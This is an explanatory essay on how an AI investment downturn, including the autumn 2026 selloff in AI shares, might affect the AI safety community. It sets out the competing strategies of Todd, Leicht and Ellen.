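# How the AI safety community should plan for a sharp downturn in AI investment

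## How AI is paid for, and what a downturn would be

Advanced artificial intelligence has so far cost more to build than it earns. Investors and lenders cover the difference because they expect much larger profits later, but they can change their minds. Here, a downturn means a large and lasting fall in the market value of AI companies, whether or not spending on AI also falls. AI shares fell steeply in October and November 2026, and by early December the market had recovered only part of the loss.

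The prospect of a downturn matters to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, policy advocates, campaigners and funders who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Some of them test models for dangerous abilities or look for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others draft laws, lobby for them or organise protests. By rough counts, the community had a little over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, and it has probably grown since. Some work for AI companies and others for governments, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the independent organisations depend on donations, and for years the largest donor has been Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some donors hold AI shares, so a crash could also reduce the community's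 funding.

Members of the AI safety community disagree about how to prepare. Some want to protect their work by lengthening each organisation's runway (how many months it can operate on the money it has) and by mission hedging, which means investing so that they have more money if the problem they work on turns out to be worse. Others hope for a policy window, a short period in which a law that was politically impossible can pass, and would use it to restrict AI companies. Still others think a crash should change people's timelines, meaning their probability distributions over when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The memory of the AI winters of the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funding for AI and interest in it collapsed for years, influences all of these views. Which response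 makes sense depends a good deal on what exactly has crashed.

### Share prices, capital spending and progress

Talk of an "AI bubble" conflates the price of AI shares, the amount companies spend on AI, and the rate at which AI systems improve. These influence one another, but each can fall without the others falling.

A share price is what buyers will pay now for a claim on future profits, so it depends on interest rates as well as on AI. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar of profit due in ten years is worth about 61 cents today. At 7 percent it is worth about 51 cents, or 17 percent less, though nothing about the company has changed. AI shares are sensitive to interest rates because investors expect most of the profits to come years from now. Share prices can also fall when sales are excellent. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8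 billion in mid-November, more than double that of a year earlier, but its shares lost 23 percent that week, as Croucher recounted in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026).

Capital spending is the money companies put into long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. It can fall while share prices rise. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager whom Croucher quotes, thinks slower spending could free up cash at the big cloud companies and prolong the boom. AI progress could also continue if spending fell. Researchers often describe what goes into a model as effective compute, which is the computing power used multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Data centres supply the computing power, so a company that cannot afford another one can still improve its algorithms, although it needs some computing power to test them.

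Progress, meaning what the best models can do, could stall without an immediate fall in prices or spending, since companies might keep building data centres to sell existing models to more customers. Progress can also hurt the companies that make it by lowering the prices they can charge. The price of using leading models has dropped by more than half since a peak in June 2026, as 许 reported in *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*, an article on AI debt for a Chinese financial news site, while openly available models of nearly the same quality have spread at very low cost. A seller whose price has halved needs twice the usage to earn the same revenue.

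### Who pays

Most of the money still comes from the hyperscalers, giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta. Until recently they could pay for data centres from the earnings of their advertising, retail and software businesses. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *Financing the AI boom*. They expected the planned investment to outgrow operating cash flow and push companies into debt. They judged the risk to financial stability moderate, but pointed out that share prices had risen far more than the prices of AI companies' debt, which meant that shareholders were counting on more success than lenders were.

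Bank of America's analysts have estimated the gap, 许 reports. For eight companies, including the four above, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, they expect $3.3 trillion of operating cash flow from 2026 to 2028 and $3.7 trillion of capital spending, $2.9 trillion of it on AI. The companies' own cash would cover almost nine-tenths of the capital spending, before dividends and share buybacks. But this varies by company. Microsoft can fund its own spending, while CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, relies on borrowed money.

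Companies usually fill the gap with debt because it is cheaper than issuing shares. Debt costs a hyperscaler about 5 percent a year after tax, while money from new shares costs more than 11 percent. By September 2026, companies had issued $568 billion of AI-related dollar debt that year, according to Bank of America. Of that, $259 billion was investment-grade bonds and $256 billion was private credit and other privately negotiated loans. Investment funds make these loans directly to borrowers, and outsiders learn little about them.

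Selling shares brings in less money, and less steadily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised more than $93 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, the largest such offering ever. But investment in AI companies worldwide had already fallen from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, according to figures cited in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). A few very large deals can swing these totals, so the decline may have been less regular than it looks, but it began well before the selloff.

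Chipmakers have become financiers too. Nvidia buys a stake in an AI developer or a small cloud company, which spends the money on buying or renting Nvidia's chips. Nvidia books the sale as revenue, and investors value Nvidia more highly because its revenue has grown. Guarantees have a similar effect. Minevich writes that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, its own customer, and has agreed to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave fails to sell through 2032. Broadcom, another chip designer, guaranteed $31 billion of a $35 billion debt package. The guaranteed notes paid 5.75 percent interest and the others 8.5 percent, though part of that difference reflects the unguaranteed notes' lower priority for repayment if the borrower fails.

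### Where the chain is weak

In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that AI valuations rest on very ambitious earnings expectations and that circular financing makes the true demand hard to gauge. The review cites forecasts that the biggest US technology companies' capital spending could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Croucher reports that the review also found that free cash flow, the operating cash left over after capital spending, turned negative in 2026 at most of the US hyperscalers.

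The $5.5 trillion figure is uncertain. S&P Global Ratings expects more than $7 trillion from six companies between 2025 and 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), while Bank of America expects about $5 trillion for AI data centres over the same years. The turn in free cash flow is better established and probably more important, because companies that once built at whatever pace they liked now need lenders to agree.

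Much of what the hyperscalers owe does not yet count as debt. A hyperscaler signs a long contract to use a data centre that someone else will build, and the builder borrows against the promised payments. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler records the lease only when the building comes into use. The ECB put such commitments at more than $4 trillion across eight companies in mid-2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, 2026). The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion across seven companies. For example, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of a joint venture that owns Meta's $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana, and the whole debt stayed off Meta's books. If earnings disappoint, the leases still start on schedule,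 adding debt to the companies' balance sheets when they are less able to carry it.

The chain seems most likely to break at the small cloud companies. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent, which shows that lenders doubt they will be repaid, and Minevich cites a Reuters estimate of a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years. The yield rose that high even though Nvidia had already promised to buy unsold capacity. If a chipmaker guarantees a borrower, a default could damage both companies. Valuations link the larger companies similarly. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and report a gain when its value rises, so a fall in its shares would lower their profits.

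The comparison with 2008 is debatable. Both periods involve hidden obligations and opaque lending. But the largest borrowers this time are among the most profitable companies in the world, and the ECB does not think euro area banks have material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though their ties to investment funds could hurt them. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in a letter of 6 November that heavy bond issuance had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs but had so far affected other companies only slightly and temporarily. Lenders had already pushed back once, in July, when the spread on AI debt (the extra interest they demand over safe government bonds) widened so sharply that some companies postponed bond sales.

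The ECB also warned that a credit-fuelled boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI goes on to transform the world economy, as 潇湘 reported in *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026). The telecom boom of the late 1990s ended that way, though the networks outlasted many of the companies that built them.

### The selloff of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached their record on 6 October. Over the next six weeks they fell 47.5 percent, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent, according to the chart in Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). By the low point on 20 November, Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value.

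Much of the damage came late. On 12 November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned amid a personal scandal that also raised questions about chip exports to China. The next day the bank HSBC cut its target price for Nvidia from $360 to $170, and shares in its rival AMD fell 8.75 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) quoted Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, who saw the resignation as the end of Nvidia's lending to its customers and called it "a short-term death blow to the industry". Nvidia later said only that it would be more selective about such support.

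On 18 November the ECB warned that a shift in the story investors tell about AI "could trigger an abrupt market repricing", as quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). Anthropic listed the next day at $83 a share, reached $115.10 soon after trading opened, and closed on 20 November at $88.91. Nvidia fell 14 percent that day, the Nasdaq 5.3 percent and the S&P 500 3.7 percent. The Nasdaq lost 10 percent over the week, its worst weekly loss since 2020.

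Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the company's shares jumped 30 percent, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026). They were still about a third below their October record. The selling resumed on Tuesday, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026), and Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price.

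Stocks fell again on Friday 4 December. The Nasdaq lost 2.37 percent to close at 24,186.78, the S&P 500 lost 1.47 percent and Nvidia lost 7.81 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That close and the earlier percentages imply that the Nasdaq was roughly 7 percent above its 20 November level and 12 percent below its 6 October level. Two pieces of news caused the falls. OpenAI's annualised revenue, the latest month's sales scaled up to a year, had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target for the quarter, after customers gave its new model GPT-6.2 a muted reception. Nvidia was also late with its quarterly filing to the US securities regulator. Oracle, which has built heavily for AI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and data centre companies including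 CoreWeave fell too, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 percent to a new high, their seventh daily gain in a row, on a day when the main index of chip shares lost 6.4 percent, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), a market report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. The seven-day streak is consistent with Deutscher's record of a 1 percent rise on 25 November, which was the seventh trading day counting back, allowing for Thanksgiving.

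Analysts have suggested many causes. Bomey lists falling confidence that AI spending can last, tighter credit, the trouble at Nvidia, a regulator's investigation of its accounts, votes against new data centres in the November elections and the threat of stricter export controls. The technology analyst Dan Ives blamed a "perfect storm" of much the same things plus rising interest rates, and called the selling a panic. Croucher gives most weight to interest rates, arguing that Anthropic's listing tested high valuations when ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5 percent. Two months of prices are not enough to judge between all these explanations, but none of them includes a complaint that AI models have stopped improving.

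### Four kinds of downturn

A fall in AI shares could belong to any of four scenarios, which differ in what happens to spending, sales and the technology.

| Scenario | What happens | What the data would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Repricing | AI share prices fall, but capital spending and AI progress continue | Companies keep or raise their spending plans, chip orders hold, and large borrowers still sell bonds at modest spreads |
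| Credit-led bust | Lenders and investors withdraw and companies cut spending, though models keep improving and selling | Spreads jump, bond sales fail, and builders abandon data centres while AI revenue is still growing |
| Revenue-led bust | Models keep improving, but AI companies earn too little from them to justify the spending | Several AI developers miss sales targets, prices fall faster than usage grows, and data centres stand partly idle |
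| Capability-led bust | AI progress itself disappoints, and prices and spending fall as a result | New models barely beat old ones on tests and at work despite more computing power, and companies then lower their forecasts |

Once a bust is well under way, the last three would be hard to tell apart, because all of them end in low share prices and cancelled projects. The order of events is a better guide. If lenders retreat while customers are still queuing for computing power, the bust began with credit. If sales stall before lenders retreat, it began with revenue. Interest rates make the cause harder to identify, because a central bank can start a credit squeeze for reasons unrelated to AI. On 4 December, traders put the chance of another Federal Reserve rate increase the following week at about 95 percent.

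So far the selloff looks most like a repricing. Nvidia raised its revenue forecast for 2027, and Micron, a maker of memory chips, has already sold three-quarters of what it can produce that year. The ECB, despite its warnings, found that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. But this reading is tentative. Companies commit to data centres long in advance, so orders lag behind sentiment, and Nvidia's strong quarter ended before the worst of the selling. Nvidia's figures are also in some doubt, because it disclosed a material weakness in its controls over financial reporting when it confirmed the late filing, according to 每日经济新闻.

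CoreWeave's bond yields and Nvidia's new caution about backing its customers are limited signs of a credit-led bust. The trouble has not clearly spread to the largest companies, which can still borrow, though it now costs them more. OpenAI's flat sales are the best evidence for a revenue-led bust. But Anthropic's shares rose to a record while others fell, which suggests that investors have not concluded that AI models are unprofitable. Customers may be moving between AI developers, or investors may now expect the developers to prosper but think that too many data centres have been built. A capability-led bust has the least support. The closest evidence is the muted response to GPT-6.2, which is a report about one company's sales.

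After two months, it is too early to say whether this is a downturn, meaning a lasting fall. The next substantial evidence will come in early 2027, when the hyperscalers report their results for the final quarter of 2026 and announce their spending plans for the new year.

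## The first view: a crash would hurt AI safety, so protect its money and credibility

In May 2024, while Nvidia's shares were still climbing, Benjamin Todd warned people who work on AI safety that a crash in AI shares could damage their field even if AI kept improving. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. He still had about half of his stock investments in AI companies, especially chipmakers, because he thought the market underestimated AI's long-term effects.

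### From share prices to morale

Todd noted that Nvidia had lost about 60 percent of its value in 2022 and more than half in 2018, so another halving would not be unusual. He used option prices to estimate a roughly 15 percent chance of one within a year. AI software would also have to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year within a couple of years, and close to a trillion by 2030, for the spending on chips to pay off. Companies could sell very useful products and still miss that target if they captured too little of the value they created, or captured it too slowly. Todd thought a single year in which AI revenue failed to double might be enough to start a selloff. A recession or higher interest rates could also start one, and some bubbles end for no visible reason once new buyers run out.

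A crash would then leave the people who fund safety work with less money. As far as Todd could tell, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, still held Meta shares, and other donors owned stakes in Anthropic. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, so even diversified donors might see their wealth halve. He expected funding to tighten less than it did in 2023, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to AI safety.

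A crash would also hurt the reputations of people who had loudly warned about AI. They could look like alarmists, or as if they had fallen for another bubble. New laws could become harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. Todd did not think this reaction would be rational. He estimated that a 50 percent fall in AI shares might lengthen his own timelines by a couple of years but would barely change how many resources he thought AI safety deserved. The delay would give researchers more time, but it would not make the eventual systems any safer.

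Finally, he expected the losses to make one another worse. Morale would drop as funders cut projects and journalists attacked a field that seemed to have been wrong. Demoralised people would then quarrel in public, which would give journalists more to write about.

FTX's collapse is an imperfect precedent for this spiral. Much of the harm to the field's reputation came from Bankman-Fried's fraud, and an ordinary fall in share prices wouldn't be nearly as disgraceful. The funding part of the argument is stronger, because it depends only on donors owning assets that lose value together.

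Todd thought that if a crash slowed AI down, the field would at least have more time to do its work, though less money, a trade that mission hedging deliberately accepts. But safety funding could fall without AI slowing down. A reader of his newsletter later argued that AI progress depends so heavily on growing investment that a burst bubble would slow it far more than the dotcom crash slowed the internet. Todd replied that shares could fall without investment falling much, though he found this less plausible than when he first wrote, since debt now pays for much more of the computing power. He added that past spending had already locked in a good deal of growth, so cuts might take a couple of years to have much effect. If so, safety organisations could have much less money and almost no extra time for the first two years after a crash.

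### What Todd's readers objected to

Several readers worried less about donors losing money on AI shares than about donors owning them at all. One urged donors to sell, because people who expect to give away a fortune made from AI companies have a reason to oppose halting AI development, even if the shares are in a charitable fund and can't enrich them personally. Todd shared some of this unease but thought selling would cost too much. Suppose AI companies grew from 5 percent of the stock market's value to 50 percent. AI shares would have outperformed the whole market about tenfold, so a donor who had bought the whole market would have roughly a tenth as much as one who had bought only AI, just when safety work most needed money. Selling would not protect anyone's reputation either, since advocates can look alarmist even if they own no AI shares.

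Another reader proposed the opposite bet. Someone who doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe in time might hold investments that rise when AI shares fall, so they have money to spend if a crash delays advanced AI by a few years.

A third could not see why a crash would discredit the field, since protesters want reckless AI companies to fail. Todd conceded that public reactions are hard to predict, and that campaigners might benefit if the companies failed for reasons they had warned about, such as accidents. But if models stopped improving, or took too long to make money, he expected people to ask why anyone had wanted to slow down a useful and apparently harmless product. The damage would therefore depend on the kind of downturn. A capability-led bust would embarrass people who had predicted fast progress. In a repricing or a credit-led bust, they would have been right about the technology,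 but the public might not notice.

### Leicht: the experts are overexposed too

Anton Leicht's August 2025 essay *Bubble Politics* is mostly about that struggle. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about the politics of AI, expected progress to survive a crash but worried about what would happen to AI policy.

His account of how a crash might start differs from Todd's. Investors can't buy "AI being a big deal". They buy chips, data centres and particular companies, and many of these bets can't all pay off. If a few countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, end up running AI models for the whole world, other governments' national data centres will have few customers. Similarly, the developers of the main models and the "wrapper" companies that build products on top of them can't both keep most of the profits. In 2025 investors were pricing both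 sides of each bet as if they would succeed. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, they will sell off whatever depended on the others.

Leicht thought it quite possible that investors would keep their money within AI by moving it to the winners, but he gave two reasons why a correction might spread. First, AI companies rely on governments for energy permits, lenient copyright rules and large orders, so a change of mood among politicians can frighten investors, whose selling then worsens the mood. Second, AI looks so much like past bubbles that even investors who believe in it may want to get out before everyone else does. Some of this autumn's trading fits the milder outcome, with Anthropic's shares rising while chip shares fell.

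Leicht argued that AI policy experts have also put nearly everything on one bet. They got officials to listen by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than the officials expected. To keep the message simple, they publicised the most dramatic test results and investment figures and said little about their doubts. Officials have notes of what they were told, and if a crash persuades them that AI was overhyped, the advocates who did most to make them take it seriously will lose the most credibility.

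He thinks safety laws would be especially vulnerable because neither the right nor the left naturally supports them. Many on the right dislike regulation, and many on the left distrust the idea that transformative AI is near, which they associate with Silicon Valley. A crash would give both groups an excuse to oppose these laws. Policies that promote AI would suffer too, since environmentalists, unions and copyright holders who had lost earlier fights could cite the falling prices as proof that they were right.

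Leicht also feared a surge of anti-AI populism, meaning crackdowns driven by anger at technology companies and only loosely connected to what AI does. He thought the experts' good record was one of the few things holding this back, and that "the bubble burst" would let an ambitious politician dismiss the experts.

Events since then have weakened this part of the argument, because the anger came before any crash. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, April 2026) described two attacks within four days on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and 13 gunshots fired at the door of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre. Leicht's later account of populism also relies less on a crash. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht argued that once any aspect of AI becomes a prominent public issue, its politics becomes volatile and loses touch with the merits of particular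 policies. A crash would be only one of several shocks that could add to that volatility.

One of his readers pointed to a different weakness in the experts' position. Many people were disappointed by GPT-5, the OpenAI model released shortly before the essay, although its abilities were roughly on trend. The reader expected this to get worse, because most people will hardly notice when AI can do two days of an expert's work instead of one. If so, share prices may become a misleading sign of AI progress, and one of the few that the public can follow.

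### Go on record, or go quiet

Todd doubted that anyone could do much about this, but he advised organisations to plan for tighter funding and individuals to take easy steps to become more resilient, including preparing themselves psychologically. He thought advocates should say publicly, in advance, that AI shares might crash. He also advised them to be careful about hyping what AI will do in the short term, because that makes the case for safety seem to depend on those predictions.

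Few people seem to have prepared much. When someone asked on an online forum how readers were preparing for a dotcom-style bust, one said they were saving for retirement and investing in their relationships, one suggested backing up a few large AI models, and another was doing nothing because a bust was "not gonna happen".

Leicht thought it was too late to go on record. Altman had already suggested that AI might be in a bubble. Leicht read this as an attempt to create quotations to point to later, and thought officials saw through it. Forecasters had begun to explain that they expected everything a bit later, or that they had only predicted transformative AI, not superintelligence. Leicht wrote that these distinctions never reached the public, and that sceptics quoted them as evidence that even believers were losing faith. So he advised people whose public standing rested on aggressive forecasts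 to do nothing and, if the bubble burst, to "go into hiding a little bit" until the conversation recovered. Insisting that they had never said shares would keep rising might be accurate, but it would remind everyone of their forecasts.

Leicht was too pessimistic, at least about the timing. Nvidia's shares did not peak until October 2026, so an advocate who publicly acknowledged the risk in August 2025 would have done so more than a year before the peak. Leicht and Todd were also discussing somewhat different statements. Todd wanted advocates to say that share prices could fall even if AI succeeds, which is a claim about markets. Most of Leicht's examples are people revising or narrowing their forecasts of the technology, which sounds much more like a retreat.

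### Who would speak instead

If AI safety advocates go quiet after a crash, other people have things ready to say. Asad Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, published a policy paper for that moment seven months before the selloff. He directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university centre that works on economic regulation, and he thanks Rohit Chopra, a former head of the US consumer finance regulator, for comments. Matthew Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, complains that politicians of all parties accept that AI will transform the world, and that even those who object to its effects are "critics, not skeptics". A crash would make his case easier to sell. The website Tech Policy Press was discussing how one might reshape AI policy and public sentiment as early as November 2025, in a podcast episode by Hendrix (2025),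 *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*

Timing is another reason not to stay silent. In a mid-2026 interview for Schneider's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht predicted that members of the US Congress would enter 2027 convinced that they had to do something about AI, and that this would create a chance to pass serious legislation. Advocates who spent 2027 waiting for the mood to improve would miss that chance. They might get another one. Someone with ten years in cryptocurrency wrote in another reply to *Bubble Politics* that a bubble can burst and return several times in a decade, and that US policy on cryptocurrency had reversed completely. But laws passed in the meantime may be hard to undo.

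Leicht's advice is easier to defend if only the boldest forecasters follow it. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, and who never predicted that investment would keep rising, has no embarrassing forecasts to hide. But AI safety has relied on a fairly small group of trusted insiders, and many of them did make bold forecasts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggested that a broader public base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Such a base would also supply people who could speak while the forecasters stayed quiet. Leicht opposed building one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), though he told a reader that he objected to engineering popular pressure and that he valued democratic engagement with these issues. Following both of his recommendations would leave the field with very few people to speak for it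 in a downturn.

### What candour would cost today

Todd's advice also has a drawback. In a later comment, he wrote that, in his experience, nothing is more likely to make people take AI risk seriously than believing that powerful AI might arrive soon. He relied on this himself in April 2025, when he urged readers to consider quitting their jobs to work on AI risks, arguing that AI might be able to accelerate science and automate skilled jobs within five years. An advocate who plays down the chance of powerful AI arriving soon may lose recruits and listeners now to gain credibility that matters only if a crash comes.

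Admitting that shares might fall should do much less damage than admitting doubt about timelines, but some audiences will put the worst interpretation on either. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and caused widespread public alarm. Steve Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, took the warnings as a sign that the industry was in trouble and desperate. Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, guessed that AI companies were preparing the ground for spending cuts. These are two small blogs and don't show what the public thinks. But both bloggers accuse AI insiders of bluffing, which is a different charge from the gullibility Todd feared, and having predicted the crash or stayed silent for a while would do little to answer it.

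The alarm also came before the fall in prices. *Edition 13* of Nick Patience's newsletter (2026) reports that by 23 September, fear of AI had moved lawmakers on several continents and had affected share prices. Some investors may therefore blame safety advocates for helping to cause the selloff, an accusation that neither Todd nor Leicht planned for.

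## The second view: a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies

Remmelt Ellen sees a crash as an opportunity, whereas Todd and Leicht hope to survive it. Ellen coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), he asked people who worry about AI whether they would try anything in a crash that they would not try otherwise. He argued in posts over the following months that they should push for limits on AI companies while the companies were weak.

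### A brief period of weakness

In Ellen's scenario, investors pull out because AI has not become profitable fast enough. The novelty of chatbots wears off, and people pay more attention to harms such as disinformation and insecure jobs. Politicians lose interest in AI executives once the industry stops backing their election campaigns. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Ellen added that executives who were distracted and short of money would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign, and that journalists would start criticizing companies they had admired. By his figures, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, so they depended on investors to keep funding them.

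The argument works even if a crash is unlikely and the industry later recovers. Ellen thinks that within 20 years companies could automate much of the world's physical work with robots, and that this would put life on Earth on a path to extinction. A crash would only delay this, but laws passed during the delay could stay in force after the industry recovered. The opportunity would be brief and a movement takes years to build, so people would have to start preparing before they knew whether a crash was coming.

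Like Todd and Leicht, Ellen expects a crash to make laws aimed at powerful AI harder to pass. But he thinks other groups want to restrict AI companies for their own reasons. Artists object to companies copying their work, environmentalists object to data centres, and workers fear for their jobs. The possible measures he lists include limits on computing power, bans on scraping data from the web, worker protections and liability for harmful products. He thinks such rules could together make it hard to develop general-purpose models commercially.

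That last step is doubtful. A limit on computing power would directly affect the most capable models, but worker protections would mostly change how employers use AI. A coalition could win many of its demands without slowing the research that worries Ellen most.

Many people in AI safety expect the opportunity to come instead from a "warning shot", an AI accident or near-disaster that frightens governments into acting. Ellen would rather not wait for an event that could kill many people. He argues that by the time an accident was serious enough to convince governments, AI might already be powerful enough to make the world much harder to protect. Companies might also win support for supposedly safer AI. And governments might not react sensibly. As an example, he points to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which continued even after some people suspected them of having caused a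 catastrophe.

Ellen's last point also weakens his own case, since a government that fails to act after a disaster may not act after a fall in share prices either. He also objects that nobody knows when a warning shot will come, but crashes are hard to predict too. In October 2024 he thought there was at least a 90 percent chance of a crash within five years. By February 2025 he had cut that to 40 percent, after seeing how much influence technology leaders had gained over the US government, and by mid-March he had raised it to 70 percent.

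### Why insiders would struggle

Ellen thinks the AI safety community has put its best-connected people in the wrong places, advising companies and governments from the inside on the assumption that AI will rapidly become more useful. A crash would make that assumption look foolish, and he thought the approach was already failing. OpenAI had closed its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. The US government was dismantling its AI Safety Institute, and Britain had renamed its own the AI Security Institute.

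He also thinks the community lacks the skills a campaign would need. Lasting reforms require agreement among civic groups that often oppose each other, and AI safety has few people who are good at bringing such groups together. It has even less experience with civil disobedience. Many protesters might also refuse its help, because safety researchers and funders have worked with AI companies while neglecting people AI already harms.

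People distrusted AI insiders even without a crash. In mid-September, three weeks before Nvidia's shares peaked, Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trusted the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

Still, Ellen's case against the inside approach is weaker for a credit-led bust, in which models would keep improving and lawmakers would need people who know how to test them. His main regulatory proposal, premarket approval, would need such people too. Companies would have to design each model for uses they had specified in advance, and independent auditors would vet the safety tests before release. Many of the people qualified to do that work are the insiders he criticises.

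### A movement without a published plan

Ellen wants donors to fund a movement outside AI safety, made up of groups with different ideologies, so that AI does not divide left and right as climate change did. These groups would press governments to enforce existing laws as well as pass new ones. He wants them to get the money at the first signs of a crash or earlier, since organisers need time to hire and train people. Giving early would also get the money out before a crash could shrink donors' fortunes, as Todd feared. Ellen also wants the money to come without conditions, because many organisers suspect donors with ties to technology companies of trying to steer them. He described a fund that suddenly cancelled a grant it had promised, for political reasons it never explained.

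The most popular reply to Ellen's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, was a complaint that it did not say what anyone should do. Ellen answered that organisers who had led one of the largest grassroots movements in recent history were working on a plan, and told readers to check back in a month. He soon published a post about mobilising quickly, with general advice on whom to fund, but again put off describing the organisers and their campaigns until the next post. His series, *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), still had only three posts that November, and none of his LessWrong posts from May 2025 to April 2026 contains the plan.

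Those later posts contain some evidence for and against his strategy. In September 2025 he shared a report that speakers at NatCon, a nationalist conservative gathering, were mostly against AI, which supports his hope for a cross-party coalition. In December he shared a journalist's inquiry about a core organiser of Stop AI, a protest group Ellen had worked with. The organiser had broken a commitment to nonviolence and left the group. Incidents like that could drive away the more cautious allies a broad movement needs.

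### The $25,000 bet

On 8 April 2025, Ellen offered a bet in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*. He would pay $3,125 if the AI market did not crash within a year and receive $25,000 if it did. These stakes were 1 to 8, not the 1 to 7 in the title, so he would break even if the chance of a crash was one in nine. He promised any winnings to organisers who could act quickly against the weakened companies, which made the bet a small hedge of the kind one of Todd's readers had proposed.

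Some readers thought the odds Ellen offered undermined his warnings. He had elsewhere guessed that a crash that year was 40 percent likely, and someone who believes that could offer much better terms. Ellen agreed with a reader who pointed out that a bettor has good reason to ask for the best odds available.

Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, accepted a version that ran to the end of 2026, with $5,000 from Ellen against his own $25,000. Ellen and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that at least two of the following would have to happen:

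- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, so its sales would have had to drop by more than half. Ellen expected investors to leave while most customers kept paying, so he had wanted the bet to measure investment. Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or a few very large deals could distort investment figures, and they compromised on revenue. Ellen gave himself about a one-in-four chance of winning, while Abramovitch put it at about 4 percent. Within two weeks Ellen had lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant he would lose $1,250 on average, but he kept to the bet.

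He lost the bet. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, and early in 2026 a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* calculated that both developers had probably already earned enough to pass the thresholds for both years. Abramovitch asked for his money, said he saw no reason to expect a crash, and offered to make a similar bet again. Nvidia's shares fell sharply that autumn, before the bet's end date, but its sales kept growing.

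So the result is fairly weak evidence about Ellen's main forecast. In March 2025 he gave a 70 percent chance that, by August 2029, investment in AI and the share prices of AI companies would both fall sharply and stay down for at least three months. That forecast is still unresolved. Worldwide investment in AI companies has dropped since early 2026, but share prices have been down for only two months.

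### Would the companies really be weak?

Even a crash that met Ellen's definition might leave AI developers in better shape than he hoped. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong commenter, pointed out that developers can cut spending on training and research quickly, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt cloud companies, and the glut of computing power would make it cheaper for developers to run their models. Ellen called this a solid point that he had forgotten, and he worried that researchers with less pressure to release products could use the cheap chips to explore new designs. He conceded that a crash was "by itself not enough to deter these companies". The missing plan therefore matters more, because deterring them would depend mostly on the campaign.

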